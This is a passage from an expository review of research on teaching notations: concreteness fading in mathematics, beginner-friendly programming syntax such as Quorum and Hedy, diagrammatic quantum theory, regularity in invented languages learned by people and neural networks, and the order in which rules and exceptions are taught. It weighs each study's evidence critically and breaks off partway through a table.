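On the test with arbitrary objects, the cups group scored 73%, compared with 44% and 50% in the two earlier studies. The remaining difference from the shapes group was not statistically significant. The shapes group did about as well as the shapes groups in those studies, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to more able students. But Trninic and colleagues changed the cups and the stories at the same time, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The cups group's lead on the numbers test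 is also weak evidence, because it became significant only after the researchers removed six students with extreme scores.

The earlier studies also excluded students who scored no better than chance on what they had just been taught. This can favour a method that many students fail to learn from, because only the students who did learn from it remain in the comparison. In the Swiss study, which kept everyone in its main analysis, all the students who scored below chance had learned with the shapes.

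The dispute therefore gives little reason to avoid concrete examples in general, but it does show that a familiar stage can lead learners away from the notation they are meant to reach. For example, students immediately understood the full cup as ordinary addition.

### A middle stage between cups and shapes

McNeil and Fyfe used Kaminski's original materials to test whether a middle stage would help. They randomly assigned undergraduates at a selective American university to three groups, and analysed results from 73 students. One group learned only with the shapes, and a second learned with cups, pizza and tennis balls. The third, the fading group, began with the cups. The researchers then replaced the cups with the Roman numerals I, II and III. The number of strokes matched the level of the liquid, so students could still see what each symbol stood for. Finally, the researchers explained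 that any symbols would do and introduced the shapes.

Every student answered 24 practice questions in total. They took one transfer test immediately afterward, another after a week and a third after three weeks. Each test used a new set of arbitrary objects and had a maximum score of 24.

| Result | Immediately | After one week | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, shapes only | 21.0 | 21.2 | 21.0 |
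| Average score, cups, pizza and tennis balls | 16.7 | 19.1 | 19.8 |
| Full marks, fading group | 45% | 45% | 70% |
| Full marks, other two groups combined | 20% | 28% | 38% |

The fading group averaged 22.9 across the three tests, compared with 20.0 for the other two groups combined. It was ahead on each test, including the one three weeks later, which students took without the worked examples they could consult during the earlier tests.

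The group that had seen only concrete versions started 4.4 points behind the shapes group, but after three weeks the difference was 1.2 points and no longer significant. McNeil and Fyfe suggest that memories may become less tied to their original setting over time, partly during sleep. The students had also practised on the two earlier tests, so the study does not separate the effects of time and practice. An immediate test alone would have made the concrete versions look much worse than they did three weeks later.

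The evidence that fading works better than symbols alone is weaker than these results suggest. The fading group averaged less than two points higher than the shapes group, and many students in both groups scored close to full marks. McNeil and Fyfe tested the fading group against the other two groups combined and did not report a separate test against the shapes group. No group went through the same three stages in reverse, so the experiment did not test whether their order matters.

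The Roman numerals are one possible reason McNeil and Fyfe's results differed from those of Kaminski's experiment, in which students went straight from cups to shapes and did worse than with shapes alone. McNeil and Fyfe also told students explicitly that the new symbols now represented the cups, which Kaminski had not done, and their students came from a more selective university. Telling students what the symbols represented may have mattered more than the numerals.

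Few notations offer a convenient middle stage between concrete objects and mathematical symbols. Braithwaite and Goldstone (2013) point out in *Integrating Formal and Grounded Representations in Combinatorics Learning* that even Roman numerals stop matching their quantities at IV.

### Fading without a middle stage

Braithwaite and Goldstone tried fading in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting possibilities. One problem asks in how many orders three horses can finish a race. A student can list the possibilities:

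ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA

A student can also calculate the answer. Any of three horses can come first, either of the remaining two can come second, and only one is left for third place, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. The list is more concrete because it shows every outcome, and its columns correspond to the numbers in the calculation.

In the first experiment, 111 undergraduates took a test, worked through four problems and took a second test. The table shows their improvement, in percentage points, on the type of problem they had practised.

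| Practice problems | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Lists, then calculations | 32 |
| Calculations only | 30 |
| Lists only | 19 |
| Calculations, then lists | 5 |

The first and last groups studied the same material in opposite orders, and the group that began with lists improved significantly more. This supports Bruner's order in another area of mathematics. But students who never saw a list did just as well as those who began with lists, so the concrete stage had no measurable benefit. On harder problems, which required students to adapt the method, the type of practice made no significant difference.

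The students who began with calculations may have done poorly partly because learners who already have a quick method see little point in a slow one. Only 28% of them followed the instruction to use lists afterwards. However, those who did improved no more than those who didn't, so reluctance doesn't fully explain the group's poor result.

Braithwaite and Goldstone suspected that students in the fading group had not seen how the lists and calculations were related. They therefore ran a second experiment, with 73 other students, that linked the two more strongly. An animation moved each part of one form across the screen to the matching part of the other, and the computer checked that students used lists when told to. The fading group still did no better than the group that used only calculations.

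These students may not have needed the help. In the first experiment, 68% of them used factorials, the standard shorthand for products such as 3 × 2 × 1, on the first test, before any teaching. For those students, the move to calculation was a small step or none at all. Children who have never met the formula might benefit more from the lists, but the experiments included no such children.

### Children who could subtract only with blocks

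*It Works Both Ways* (Uttal, Amaya and colleagues, 2013) describes subtraction lessons for children aged about seven and a half. They had just finished first grade, so few were likely to know how to subtract two-digit numbers. One group learned with plastic blocks. To work out 31 − 22, they set out three blocks of ten and one single block. They opened one of the tens to get ten more singles, took away two tens and two singles, and counted the nine singles left. A second group learned the usual written method, and a third had no lessons.

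Each experiment had 30 children, ten in each group, and all of them began with a written test of seven problems. After two days, the children in the first experiment took another written test, and those in the second took a test with blocks. The table shows the average number of additional problems they solved.

| Taught with | Final test in writing | Final test with blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Written numbers | 3.9 | 1.3 |
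| Blocks | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| No lessons | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Lessons with blocks and lessons on paper both worked, but only when the test used the same materials. Children taught with blocks did no better on paper than children who had had no lessons, and children who had mastered the written method did no better with blocks than untaught children. The groups were small, but the results in both directions suggest that blocks are not simply an easier version of written subtraction, and that the difficulty comes from changing materials rather than from symbols in particular.

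The two methods also encourage different habits. With blocks, a child can start with the tens or the singles, while the usual written method starts with the singles. The researchers taught both groups to start with the singles, but the children with blocks did so less often. On the written test, children who started with the singles tended to get more problems right. Some of the children with blocks may therefore have found a way to subtract that worked well with blocks but didn't teach them to start with the singles, as they would need to on paper.

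Uttal and colleagues also tried decorating the blocks with bright colours and patterns. Seven of the ten children who used the decorated blocks did something unrelated to the problem, such as building towers, compared with one child who used the plain ones. The two groups' test scores did not differ significantly, but the children with decorated blocks were less likely to start with the singles.

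Adults can easily overestimate how much objects explain. According to a column in American Educator (2017), adults see place value in bundles of sticks, but children see only the sticks. The children in Uttal's study had no pictures between the blocks and the written numbers, and nobody showed them how the two methods matched. The study shows that an unexplained change of materials can fail, but it doesn't show what would have prevented the failure, because no group received this help.

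### How many stages, and how large?

Fyfe and Nathan predicted that three stages would work better than two, and two better than one. At the time, they knew of no experiment that had directly compared three stages with two.

*Connecting concrete objects and abstract symbols promotes children's mathematics learning* describes a later experiment in which 138 children, nearly seven years old on average, learned about place value with blocks. One group used only the blocks, a second compared blocks and written numerals directly, and two groups moved from blocks to numerals in either two or three steps. The two groups that moved from blocks to numerals did best on the final test, but the main findings did not include an advantage for three steps over two. A more robust result was that children who had learned how the blocks and numerals corresponded scored higher on both the final test and the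 transfer test, even after accounting for how much they had learned in general. The connection between the stages may therefore matter more than how many stages there are.

An older experiment with middle-school students who had difficulties with mathematics seems to support using three stages rather than two. Frances Butler and colleagues (2003) taught fractions in ten lessons. One group had three lessons with objects, three with pictures and four with symbols, while the other had six with pictures and four with symbols. The first group did better, but it was the only one that used objects, so its success could be due to the objects themselves rather than the extra stage.

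Special-education teachers often use a similar sequence, called concrete-representational-abstract, in which students must master each stage before moving on. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Concrete-Representational-Abstract* (2025) combined studies that follow individual students taught this way and found an average effect of 0.997 out of a maximum of 1, meaning that almost every result after the teaching began was better than the results before it. This is strong evidence that the students learned, but comparing each student before and after teaching cannot show whether two stages would have worked as well as three.

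Researchers know even less about how large each stage should be, because concreteness has no unit. Fyfe and Nathan list four ways in which a representation can vary in concreteness: whether the learner can handle it, how much visual detail it has, how familiar it is, and whether it comes with a story. Replacing an apple with a photograph removes only the first of these, while replacing it with a numeral removes nearly all of them. *Towards a taxonomy of concreteness and abstraction in mathematics education* (2025) adds that researchers use "concrete" to mean familiar, tangible or specific, often without saying which. Counting stages therefore gives only a rough idea of the distance between them. The moves from cups to Roman numerals and from numerals to shapes each count as one step, but nobody has measured whether they are equally hard.

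Combining existing studies won't easily solve this problem. *Are All Domains the Same?* (2026), a meta-analysis of teaching with several representations, found that their effectiveness varied between areas of mathematics and that studies often described them in too little detail.

The theory also doesn't specify which features to remove. Fyfe and Nathan give the example of four boxes of different heights and widths. A teacher could replace them with lines that show only the heights or only the widths. Both sets of lines are equally simple, but a learner who needs to compare widths can't use the lines that show heights. A good intermediate stage has to keep the relation that the next stage depends on, so its designer has to identify that relation first.

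The number of stages a learner needs probably depends on how much they already know. Fyfe and Nathan suggest that beginners may need all three, while people who know more may need only two. The combinatorics students, most of whom had used factorials before the lesson, seem to have needed only one.

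## Notations redesigned to be easier to learn

Designers can also make a step smaller by changing the notation. In the simple measure |R(S) − K|, the distance shrinks if a notation uses more of what learners already know or requires less knowledge in total. Some programming languages do the first by replacing unfamiliar symbols with everyday words. A diagram notation for quantum theory does the second by letting students work without most of the usual mathematics.

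### Programming languages and random symbols

The syntax of a programming language is its rules for which words and symbols to use and how to arrange them. Many popular languages borrow much of their syntax from C, where `for(int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` tells the computer to carry out some instructions ten times. In Quorum, a language for beginners, the programmer writes `repeat 10 times`.

Quorum's designers tested whether such choices matter. In *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax*, Stefik and Siebert (2013) first asked students to rate how intuitive they found various words, from 0 to 10. Students who had never programmed gave "repeat" 6.9 as a word for repetition and "for" only 2.1. Students rated C++ examples about half a point higher for each year they had used the language, so experienced programmers are poor judges of what a beginner will find easy.

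The researchers then built a language called Randomo as a placebo. They replaced many of Quorum's words and symbols with characters chosen at random; for example, "if" became a colon. They kept most of Quorum's structure and the usual signs for arithmetic. If conventional syntax helps beginners, they should write more accurate programs in a conventional language than in Randomo.

The researchers randomly assigned one of six languages to each of 72 students who had never programmed. The students received example programs with a description of what each program did, but no explanation of the individual lines. They then had six minutes to write each of six short programs. They could consult the examples during the first three tasks and saw the correct answer after each. For the last three, they had to rely on memory. The table shows the average share of each program's elements that they wrote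 correctly.

| Language | Accuracy | Significantly better than Randomo? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 56% | Yes |
| Python | 53% | Yes |
| Quorum | 51% | Yes |
| Perl | 43% | No |
| Java | 40% | No |
| Randomo | 34% | – |

Perl and Java, the two languages with C-style syntax, both had higher averages than Randomo, the language with random keywords. With only about 12 students per language, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of five or ten percentage points. The data therefore don't establish that Perl and Java are no easier to understand than Randomo, although Hermans (2020) cites the result as evidence for this in *Hedy*. The experiment found no clear evidence that C-style syntax helps complete beginners. It also can't reliably rank the five real languages, among which only the difference between Ruby and Java was statistically significant.

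Comparing Quorum with Randomo is more informative because the two languages differ mainly in their words and symbols. Recognisable words raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. In an earlier experiment with 18 students, the difference was 29 points.

Everyday words made programs look more like sentences, but they did not always help, because students still had to remember where each word went. Students using Quorum wrote `repeat` correctly 58% of the time, while those using Ruby wrote `for` correctly only 18% of the time. But Quorum also required the words `then` and `end`, and in one task only one of 12 students put the inner `end` in the right places.

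The equals sign gave the clearest result. Most programming languages use `=` to store a value and `==` to test whether two values are equal. Only one of the 48 students using Perl, Java, Python or Ruby wrote `==` correctly in the task that needed it. Randomo used a randomly chosen symbol, an exclamation mark, for the comparison. Its users did no worse, with one of 12 writing it correctly. The version of Quorum in the experiment used `=` for both purposes, and 67% of its users wrote the comparison correctly. Students already read `=` as a statement of equality, so their earlier knowledge helped them instead of interfering.

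The experiment measured only the first two hours of programming, without a teacher. Some features that are hard at first may be worth learning anyway. Students wrote type annotations, which state what kind of value a variable can hold, only about half the time. Yet Stefik and Siebert cite other experiments in which languages with these annotations helped experienced programmers. Familiarity also depends on the learner, and nearly all of these students were native English speakers. In *The Teacher's Dilemma* (2025), programming teachers of bilingual pupils also valued syntax that resembles English, but some suggested that designers could avoid the language problem with symbols that belong to no language.

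### Hedy and the rules that change

Felienne Hermans, a computer scientist then at Leiden University, designed the language Hedy to teach children Python's actual syntax gradually. It is for learners from about the age of 11, and it starts with almost no punctuation and adds it level by level. The first version had 13 levels. By 2022 there were 18, according to the programming conference ECOOP (2022), and children had written more than two million programs.

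The table shows how a child could make the computer display "Hello Jason" at the first three levels.

| Level | Program | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `print Hello Jason` | The command `print` |
| 2 | `name is Jason` <br> `print Hello name` | A variable, which stores a value for later use |
| 3 | `name is Jason` <br> `print 'Hello ' name` | Quotation marks around ordinary text |

At level 2, if a child has stored "Hedy" as the name, the computer replaces the word "name" with "Hedy" wherever it appears after `print`, so `print your name is name` displays "your Hedy is Hedy". Quotation marks solve this by separating ordinary text from variables. But they also overturn a rule that children have used from the beginning, so a `print` command that worked at level 2 now produces an error.

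Hermans tried to change only one aspect of a command at a time and to leave brackets and colons until late. Repetition begins at level 5 with `repeat 5 times print 'Hello'` on one line. At level 7, children can repeat several lines by indenting them. The first line becomes `for i in range 0 to 5` at level 8, with a colon added at level 9 and round brackets at level 11.

Unlike the Initial Teaching Alphabet, Hedy changes its notation in many small steps, but at each step children may have to give up a habit they have just formed.

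Some of these habits appear in the programs people wrote during Hedy's first three weeks online, when only the first seven levels existed. Of the 9,714 programs Hermans examined, 1,363 (14%) contained an error. In 207 of these, the user had written code from an earlier level that did not work at the current one. Other users applied a new rule too widely. Thirty-five programs had quotation marks in commands that did not need them, and two from the same session had them around the variable instead of the text.

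Hermans points out that students using conventional languages make errors far more often than Hedy users. In one study of Java, even the best students submitted code with syntax errors about half the time. But half of the Hedy programs were no more than two lines long, which left few opportunities for mistakes, and the two groups of users were not comparable in other ways.

*Gradual Programming in Hedy* (Gilsing and Hermans, 2021) reports the first classroom study of Hedy, with 39 children aged 11 to 14 at a Dutch school. They had 12 one-hour online lessons over six weeks, covering the first six levels, and then answered open questions about what they had liked and found difficult. Five said that Hedy was easy to use, and five liked being able to choose their own level. One child built a fortune teller for football results at level 2. The same program in Python would have needed brackets,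 about a dozen quotation marks and an extra module for random choices.

Five other children disliked the way commands kept changing. One described level 3 as a big leap where "everything was different all of a sudden". Level 3 adds only one new symbol, the quotation mark, but the change affected every piece of text the children printed. The number of new symbols therefore greatly understates how much they had to relearn.

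The children also did not always see a reason for the change. When their teacher showed them the "your Hedy is Hedy" problem, some replied that they could just rename the variable, which was true for the short programs they were writing. Gilsing and Hermans suggest an intermediate level, 2.5, where quotation marks would be optional. This would give children time to get used to the marks, but it might not convince them that they need any.

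The signs children had learned in mathematics lessons interfered with learning the language. Level 6 uses `*` for multiplication and `/` for division, as Python does, and several children asked why they couldn't use the signs they already knew.

The study is useful for seeing where children struggled, but it cannot show whether Hedy teaches programming better than Python does, because it had no comparison group and did not test what the children had learned. Thirty-six of the 39 children had programmed before, mostly in Scratch, where users drag blocks together instead of typing. The lessons also ended before most of Python's punctuation was introduced. *Design, implementation and evaluation of the Hedy programming language*, by Gilsing, Pelay and Hermans, covers the same number of children over the same six weeks, so it does not add a second classroom.

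A little evidence suggests that a simpler start does no harm later. Hermans cites a study of eight students who seemed to suffer no disadvantage from learning Python before Java. But Python and Java are different languages with different names, which may help learners keep their rules apart. Hermans acknowledges that nobody knows whether the same holds when the rules change within a single language.

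### Quantum theory without linear algebra

The usual notation for quantum theory relies on linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. *Quantum Picturalism* (2023) reports a survey of 28 introductory university courses in quantum information, 75% of which required students to already know linear algebra. The matrices also grow quickly with the number of qubits, the basic units of quantum information. An operation on n qubits is a matrix with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, so it has 64 entries for three qubits and 256 for four.

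Bob Coecke and others have spent two decades developing an alternative called Quantum Picturalism, in which students calculate by redrawing diagrams. Each qubit is a line, or wire, and many operations are coloured dots joined by lines. The developers call the dots spiders and the lines legs.

A simple example is the CNOT gate, which flips one qubit if another has the value 1. Applying it twice in a row changes nothing. To prove this in the usual notation, a student multiplies a matrix of four rows and four columns by itself. In a diagram, each gate is a line that joins a dot on one wire to a dot of a different colour on the other, and the student can use three of the rules illustrated by Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues (2025), in *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics*:

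1. Connected dots of the same colour fuse. Each wire has two such dots, so one dot remains on each.
2. If two dots of different colours share two lines, the student can delete both lines.
3. A dot with only two legs is the same as a plain wire.

Two plain wires are left, so the gates have cancelled out. For systems of qubits, the diagrams are as powerful as the matrices, and any equation that holds in one notation can be proved in the other. Eight rules are enough to derive all the others.

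In 2023, the developers and their colleagues taught this notation to British teenagers aged 16 to 18. *Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 54 of 75 volunteers who attended the tutorials and completed the exam. The course provided 16 hours of training over eight weeks, with video lectures and live online tutorials. Most of the students knew little or nothing about quantum information beforehand.

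The students then had three weeks to complete an exam at home. Nearly all the questions came from past exams for Oxford postgraduates, although the researchers changed the terminology and removed the parts about calculating probabilities. The pass mark was 50%, and a distinction required 70%.

In the study's main results, 82% of students passed and 48% earned a distinction. These figures leave out students who failed a two-part question that asked for little more than two definitions from the course. The table shows how much the results depend on who is included.

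| Students included | Passed | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Those who answered the two-part question correctly | 82% | 48% |
| All 54 who completed the exam | 67% (36) | 37% (20) |
| All 75 who were recruited | 48% (36) | 27% (20) |

The researchers used the two-part question to identify students who had made very little effort. But a student who tried hard and understood nothing would also have failed it, so the second row is a fairer summary of how well the course worked for those who finished. The last row is the harshest reading because it treats everyone who left the study as not having passed. Many of them may have left because they were busy with school exams rather than because the notation was too hard.

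### Who took part, and compared with whom

The students had volunteered to study quantum theory in their spare time, and about a quarter attended grammar schools, which select pupils by an entrance exam, so they were not typical teenagers. Coecke and colleagues write that the researchers drew the students at random from 734 volunteers, whereas Dündar-Coecke and colleagues call the same selection purposive sampling, which normally means choosing people who suit the study. Even a random draw from these volunteers would tell us little about an ordinary class.

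Dündar-Coecke and colleagues found no reliable correlation between exam scores and school grades, and suggest that the diagrams may help students who struggle with conventional teaching. The evidence for this is weak because only 37 students supplied the necessary information. The correlation with mathematics grades was 0.27, and a study this small could easily miss a real correlation of that strength.

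Coecke and Kissinger, who helped to develop the notation, marked the exam. Each worked without seeing the other's marks, and a third examiner joined them for ten scripts they disagreed on. Coecke's marks were significantly higher than Kissinger's, but about 65% of all students passed however the researchers combined the marks. The three weeks at home are a more serious concern because nobody could check whether students had help.

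The study's largest gap is that it had no comparison group. Nobody taught similar volunteers the same material with matrices for 16 hours, so the results don't show how much of the students' success came from the diagrams and how much from their enthusiasm or the small tutorial groups. *Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021) describes an earlier plan to give the same tasks to school pupils and Oxford postgraduates. Dündar-Coecke and colleagues did not make this comparison, and note that a proper one would need a larger study. It would also test something slightly different, because the Oxford course has three times as many hours of lectures.

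### A large step or a smaller one

A teenager who passes questions from a postgraduate exam after 16 hours has taken an enormous step compared with the usual route. In England, matrices are taught only in Further Mathematics, which fewer than one in twenty state-school A-level students took in 2021. Most such teenagers would have needed to learn matrices and complex numbers before attempting the same questions in the standard notation.

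But the diagrams made that mathematics unnecessary, so the students did not learn it in the 16 hours. The only mathematics they had to know in advance was how to work with angles. The course introduced the rules in stages, with wires and boxes in the first week, coloured dots in the third, and the last major rule in the eighth. The study is therefore better evidence that a redesigned notation can remove prerequisites than that people can manage without them.

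The diagrams did less to simplify the physics. A student can learn to redraw a diagram correctly with only a vague idea of what it represents. When students chose the tutorials they had understood best, 50 of the 54 named the one that introduced the coloured dots. Only nine named the tutorial on causality, which covered how quantum processes fit with Einstein's theory of relativity. That tutorial came later and built on more material, which may explain part of the difference. Still, one student said the third exam question, which many found the hardest, was about concepts rather than manipulating diagrams. Another wanted to know more about how the system connected to physics.

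How much distance the redesign saved also depends on what the student does next. Researchers at Google and the quantum-computing company Quantinuum use these diagrams, and someone who joins them can keep using the notation, whereas concreteness fading eventually replaces its objects and pictures with symbols. But a student who goes on to a conventional physics degree will still need linear algebra, and the study did not test whether learning the diagrams first makes the matrices easier to learn. It also did not test how much the students remembered months later.

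### Languages with regular parts

The diagrams are appealing partly because the same few rules apply to a circuit of any size. Experiments with invented languages have examined regularity more directly. Linguists call an expression compositional if its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts. "White horse" is compositional. The German word "Schimmel" means the same thing, but a learner couldn't work that out from the German words for "white" and "horse".

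Regularity can greatly reduce how much there is to learn. Suppose a language describes 4 shapes that can each move in 8 directions. If every combination has an unrelated name, the learner must memorise 4 × 8 = 32 names. If each name combines a part for the shape with a part for the direction, the learner needs only 4 + 8 = 12 parts and a rule for joining them. The difference grows with the size of the language. With 20 shapes and 20 directions, the learner needs 40 parts and the joining rule instead of 400 names.

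Limor Raviv and colleagues tested whether adults benefit from this, using ten small languages that groups of people had invented in an earlier experiment to communicate about unfamiliar shapes moving across a screen. Some languages were almost entirely irregular. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) gives the example of "kuim" and "goom", two names for the same shape moving in different directions. In a more regular language, the corresponding names were "fest-ii" and "fest-ui".

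To measure regularity, the researchers compared every pair of scenes in a language. The difference in meaning between two scenes is

(1 if the shapes differ, otherwise 0) + (difference in direction, in degrees) / 180

The difference between two names is the number of letters you must change to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the name. "Kuim" and "goom" differ in three of four letters, or 0.75. "Fest-ii" and "fest-ui" differ in one of seven characters, or 0.14. A language's structure score is the correlation between the differences in names and the differences in scenes, so it is high if similar scenes tend to have similar names.

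Adults learned the more regular languages faster and more accurately. They also named new scenes more systematically, and different learners of the same language were more likely to choose similar names. The names were new to every learner, so familiar words cannot explain the result.

Galke and colleagues then gave the same ten languages to neural networks. They showed GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, a list of scenes with their names and asked it to name others. They also trained 1,000 small recurrent networks from scratch to produce names one letter at a time. The table shows some names that people and networks gave to scenes they had not seen.

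| Regularity of the language | Scene | Person | Recurrent network | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Shape 2, 360° | kokoke | seefe | tik-tik |
| Fairly high | Shape 3, 360° | muif-i | muif-a | muif-i |
| Fairly high | Shape 1, 225° | fas-huif | fas-huif | fas-huif |
| High | Shape 4, 60° | smut-tkk | smut-tk | smut-ttk |

The learners had no pattern to follow in the irregular language, so they invented unrelated names, but in the regular ones they agreed on the part of the name that described the shape and differed at most in the ending.

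The networks memorised names much better than people did. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong name for 7% of the scenes it had studied and the recurrent networks for 14%, compared with 33% for people. Yet both kinds of network also named new scenes more systematically when the language was more regular, so limited human memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Galke and colleagues suggest that regularity also helps because the parts of a regular language recur in many names, so a learner who practises one name also practises parts of others.

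The researchers did not vary the regularity of these languages while holding everything else constant. The groups that invented regular languages may also have chosen shorter or more distinct names, and such effects are hard to separate with only ten languages. The results still fit the simple count of parts, and networks showed a similar pattern to people, which makes it less likely that the human result was due to chance.

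Regular structure and familiar words help in different ways, and a notation can have one without the other. Randomo kept most of Quorum's structure but not its words, and students did much worse with it. The invented languages had no familiar words, but people could still work out names they hadn't been taught. This ability would also help people learning words for machine concepts, if those words can be combined as regularly as "muif" and "i".

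## Experiments on the order in which rules are taught

Few real notations are as regular as the best of these invented languages. English spelling and most grammars have rules with exceptions, so a teacher has to decide whether to introduce the exceptions at once or let learners practise the rule first. Practising the rule alone makes the first step smaller, but learners may then keep applying the rule where it doesn't work. Experimenters can compare the two approaches using made-up rules, which nobody knows beforehand.

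### Six bugs that fit a rule and two that don't

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught 207 adults to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in their wings, body pattern and antennae, each of which came in two forms, making eight different bugs. The researchers varied the role of each feature from person to person, so the table shows just one version of the task.

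| Body and antennae | Round wings | Double wings |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts, short antennae | Good | Bad |
| Hearts, long antennae | Good | Bad |
| Stripes, long antennae | Good | Bad |
| Stripes, short antennae | Bad | Good |

A learner who looks only at the wings gets six of the eight bugs right. The two in the bottom row are exceptions, and to recognise them the learner must also look at the body and antennae.

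Participants saw 240 bugs in five blocks of 48 and learned after each answer whether it was correct. Everyone saw 60 exceptions, in one of three orders.

| Order | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple first | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Mixed | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Complex first | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

A final test showed each bug twice, without feedback. The researchers then worked out which strategy best fitted each person's answers.

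| Strategy on the final test | Simple first (72 people) | Mixed (63 people) | Complex first (72 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and exceptions | 65.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| Rule alone | 22.2% | 30.2% | 56.9% |
| Another strategy or guessing | 12.5% | 25.4% | 23.6% |

All three groups had the same amount of practice, and a simple count of what they had to learn would give the same distance for each, so the order alone made a large difference. The simple-first group was also more accurate than the mixed group on the regular bugs, so it did not learn the exceptions at the expense of the rule.

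Forgetting probably contributed a lot to the complex-first group's poor result. These participants saw no exceptions in the last block before the test, while half the bugs in the simple-first group's last block were exceptions. During training, 65.5% of complex-first participants who used the rule and the exceptions in one block still did so in the next, compared with 94.8% in the simple-first group.

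The researchers checked this explanation with neural networks trained on the same sequences of bugs. When they added a final block with the same mix of bugs for every network, the complex-first networks caught up with the mixed ones, and the simple-first networks kept about two-thirds of their advantage on exceptions. The human participants had no such final block, so the gap between 65.3% and 44.4% may also be somewhat too large.

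*Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding* (Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that points the same way. People learned which flowers preferred sun and which preferred shade. One group saw exceptions to the rule from the start, and the other saw them only after 48 regular flowers. The second group did better on exceptions in the final test, but the gain came from only one of the two exceptions. The first group scored below chance on that exception, which suggests that they were applying the rule to it. The other exception looked more like the rest of its own category, and both groups classified it fairly well.

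### Why a rule can hide its exceptions

People tend to learn the rule first even when nobody arranges the examples. In Rubruck and colleagues' experiment, the mixed group classified only 44% of exceptions correctly in the first block, when guessing would have given 50%. By the third block, nearly half the group was using the rule alone and a quarter had also learned the exceptions.

The researchers explain this with a theory about neural networks. A network adjusts its connections after each bug to reduce its error. The wings predict the right answer for most bugs, so the early adjustments mainly strengthen the network's response to wings. Eventually, its internal activity distinguishes the bugs almost entirely by their wings, which the researchers call compression. The body and antennae then have very little effect on that activity, and because the size of each adjustment depends partly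 on the activity, the network is slow to start using them again.

As the share of exceptions grows, the network makes more errors if it relies on wings alone, so it has to use other features as well to tell the bugs apart. The researchers call this process "curriculum unlearning" because the order of the examples helps the learner abandon a solution that is too simple.

They measured compression with the participation ratio. Suppose that λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts by which the network's responses to the eight bugs vary along different directions. The ratio is

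(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 1 if the responses vary along a single direction and 2 if they vary equally along two. At the end of training, it averaged 2.37 for simple-first networks and 2.27 for mixed ones. The difference is small, but higher ratios were strongly correlated with accuracy on the exceptions (a correlation of 0.70).

The researchers trained one small network for each participant, on exactly the bugs that person had seen. On the test, 51.4% of the simple-first networks followed the rule and the exceptions, compared with 41.3% of the mixed networks and 29.2% of the complex-first networks. The ranking matches the human one, although the gaps are smaller. Some of the resemblance comes from the design, because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and amount of random noise to match people's average accuracy. But simple-first networks did better on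 exceptions than mixed ones in 34 of the 35 combinations of settings they tried.

It is harder to show that people compress what they learn in the same way. The researchers looked at response times, since someone who ignores the body and antennae has no reason to take longer over an exception. In the third block, when all groups saw the same share of exceptions, the simple-first group took 14.7% longer over exceptions than over regular bugs, and the mixed group took 7.8% longer. By then, more people in the simple-first group had apparently begun to notice the exceptions. But the slower answers do not show what had changed in their minds, because people who had simply memorised two odd bugs would slow down in much the same way.

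### Teaching people to ignore features

If the simple-first order helps people reconsider features they have been ignoring, it should help most when they have become used to ignoring them. A second experiment, with 1,027 people, tested this prediction. Participants first learned to classify about 240 bugs of a different colour. For half the participants, a single feature determined the answer, and for the rest, it depended on two features together. For example, bugs with round wings could be good if they had hearts and bad if they had stripes, while the reverse was true for bugs with double wings, so neither feature was useful alone.

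Everyone then did the task with six regular bugs and two exceptions, in either the simple-first or the mixed order. The new bugs again differed in their wings, bodies and antennae, but with new shapes and patterns. The table shows how many people were using the rule and the exceptions in the last block of training.

| Features that mattered in the earlier task | Mixed | Simple first | Difference |
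|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41.7% | 78.8% | 37.1 points |
| Two in combination | 51.4% | 73.4% | 22.0 points |

As the theory predicts, the order had a larger effect on people who had practised looking at a single feature. This was also true on the final test, where the simple-first order improved their accuracy on exceptions more than the other group's.

Among people who had learned the one-feature task, those who concentrated most on the relevant feature gained most from the simple-first order. The researchers could estimate how narrowly each person was paying attention because people slow down slightly when a feature they are watching changes from one bug to the next.

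Networks showed the same pattern. After the one-feature task, the simple-first order raised their accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 after the two-feature task. The researchers then repeated the simulation with networks whose internal responses were fixed, so that only the connections to the output could change. In these networks, the earlier task no longer affected how much the order helped, which supports the idea that compression had caused the difference.

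However, the simple-first order still improved these frozen networks' accuracy on exceptions by about 11 points, whichever task they had learned first. Frozen networks can't compress anything, so the order must also help for some other reason, which the experiments did not identify. Compression may still explain why some learners benefit more than others.

### Rules that a program discovered

The researchers in these experiments wrote the rules themselves. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues instead taught people rules that a computer program had found, and measured whether the program's explanations helped.

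The Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Nine territories lie on three islands, and a player wins by occupying a whole island or three territories that have the same resource. The disguise made people less likely to use strategies they already knew.

The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The researchers gave it the idea of a pair, in which a player holds two of the three territories needed for a win and the third is free. The program found separate rules for positions that the first player can win in one, two and three moves.

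| Moves needed to win | Rule in plain words | Effect of explanations on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| One | Make the move that wins | No clear effect |
| Two | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none | Higher scores |
| Three | Make a move that gives you one pair, then use the two-move rule once your opponent has blocked it | Lower scores |

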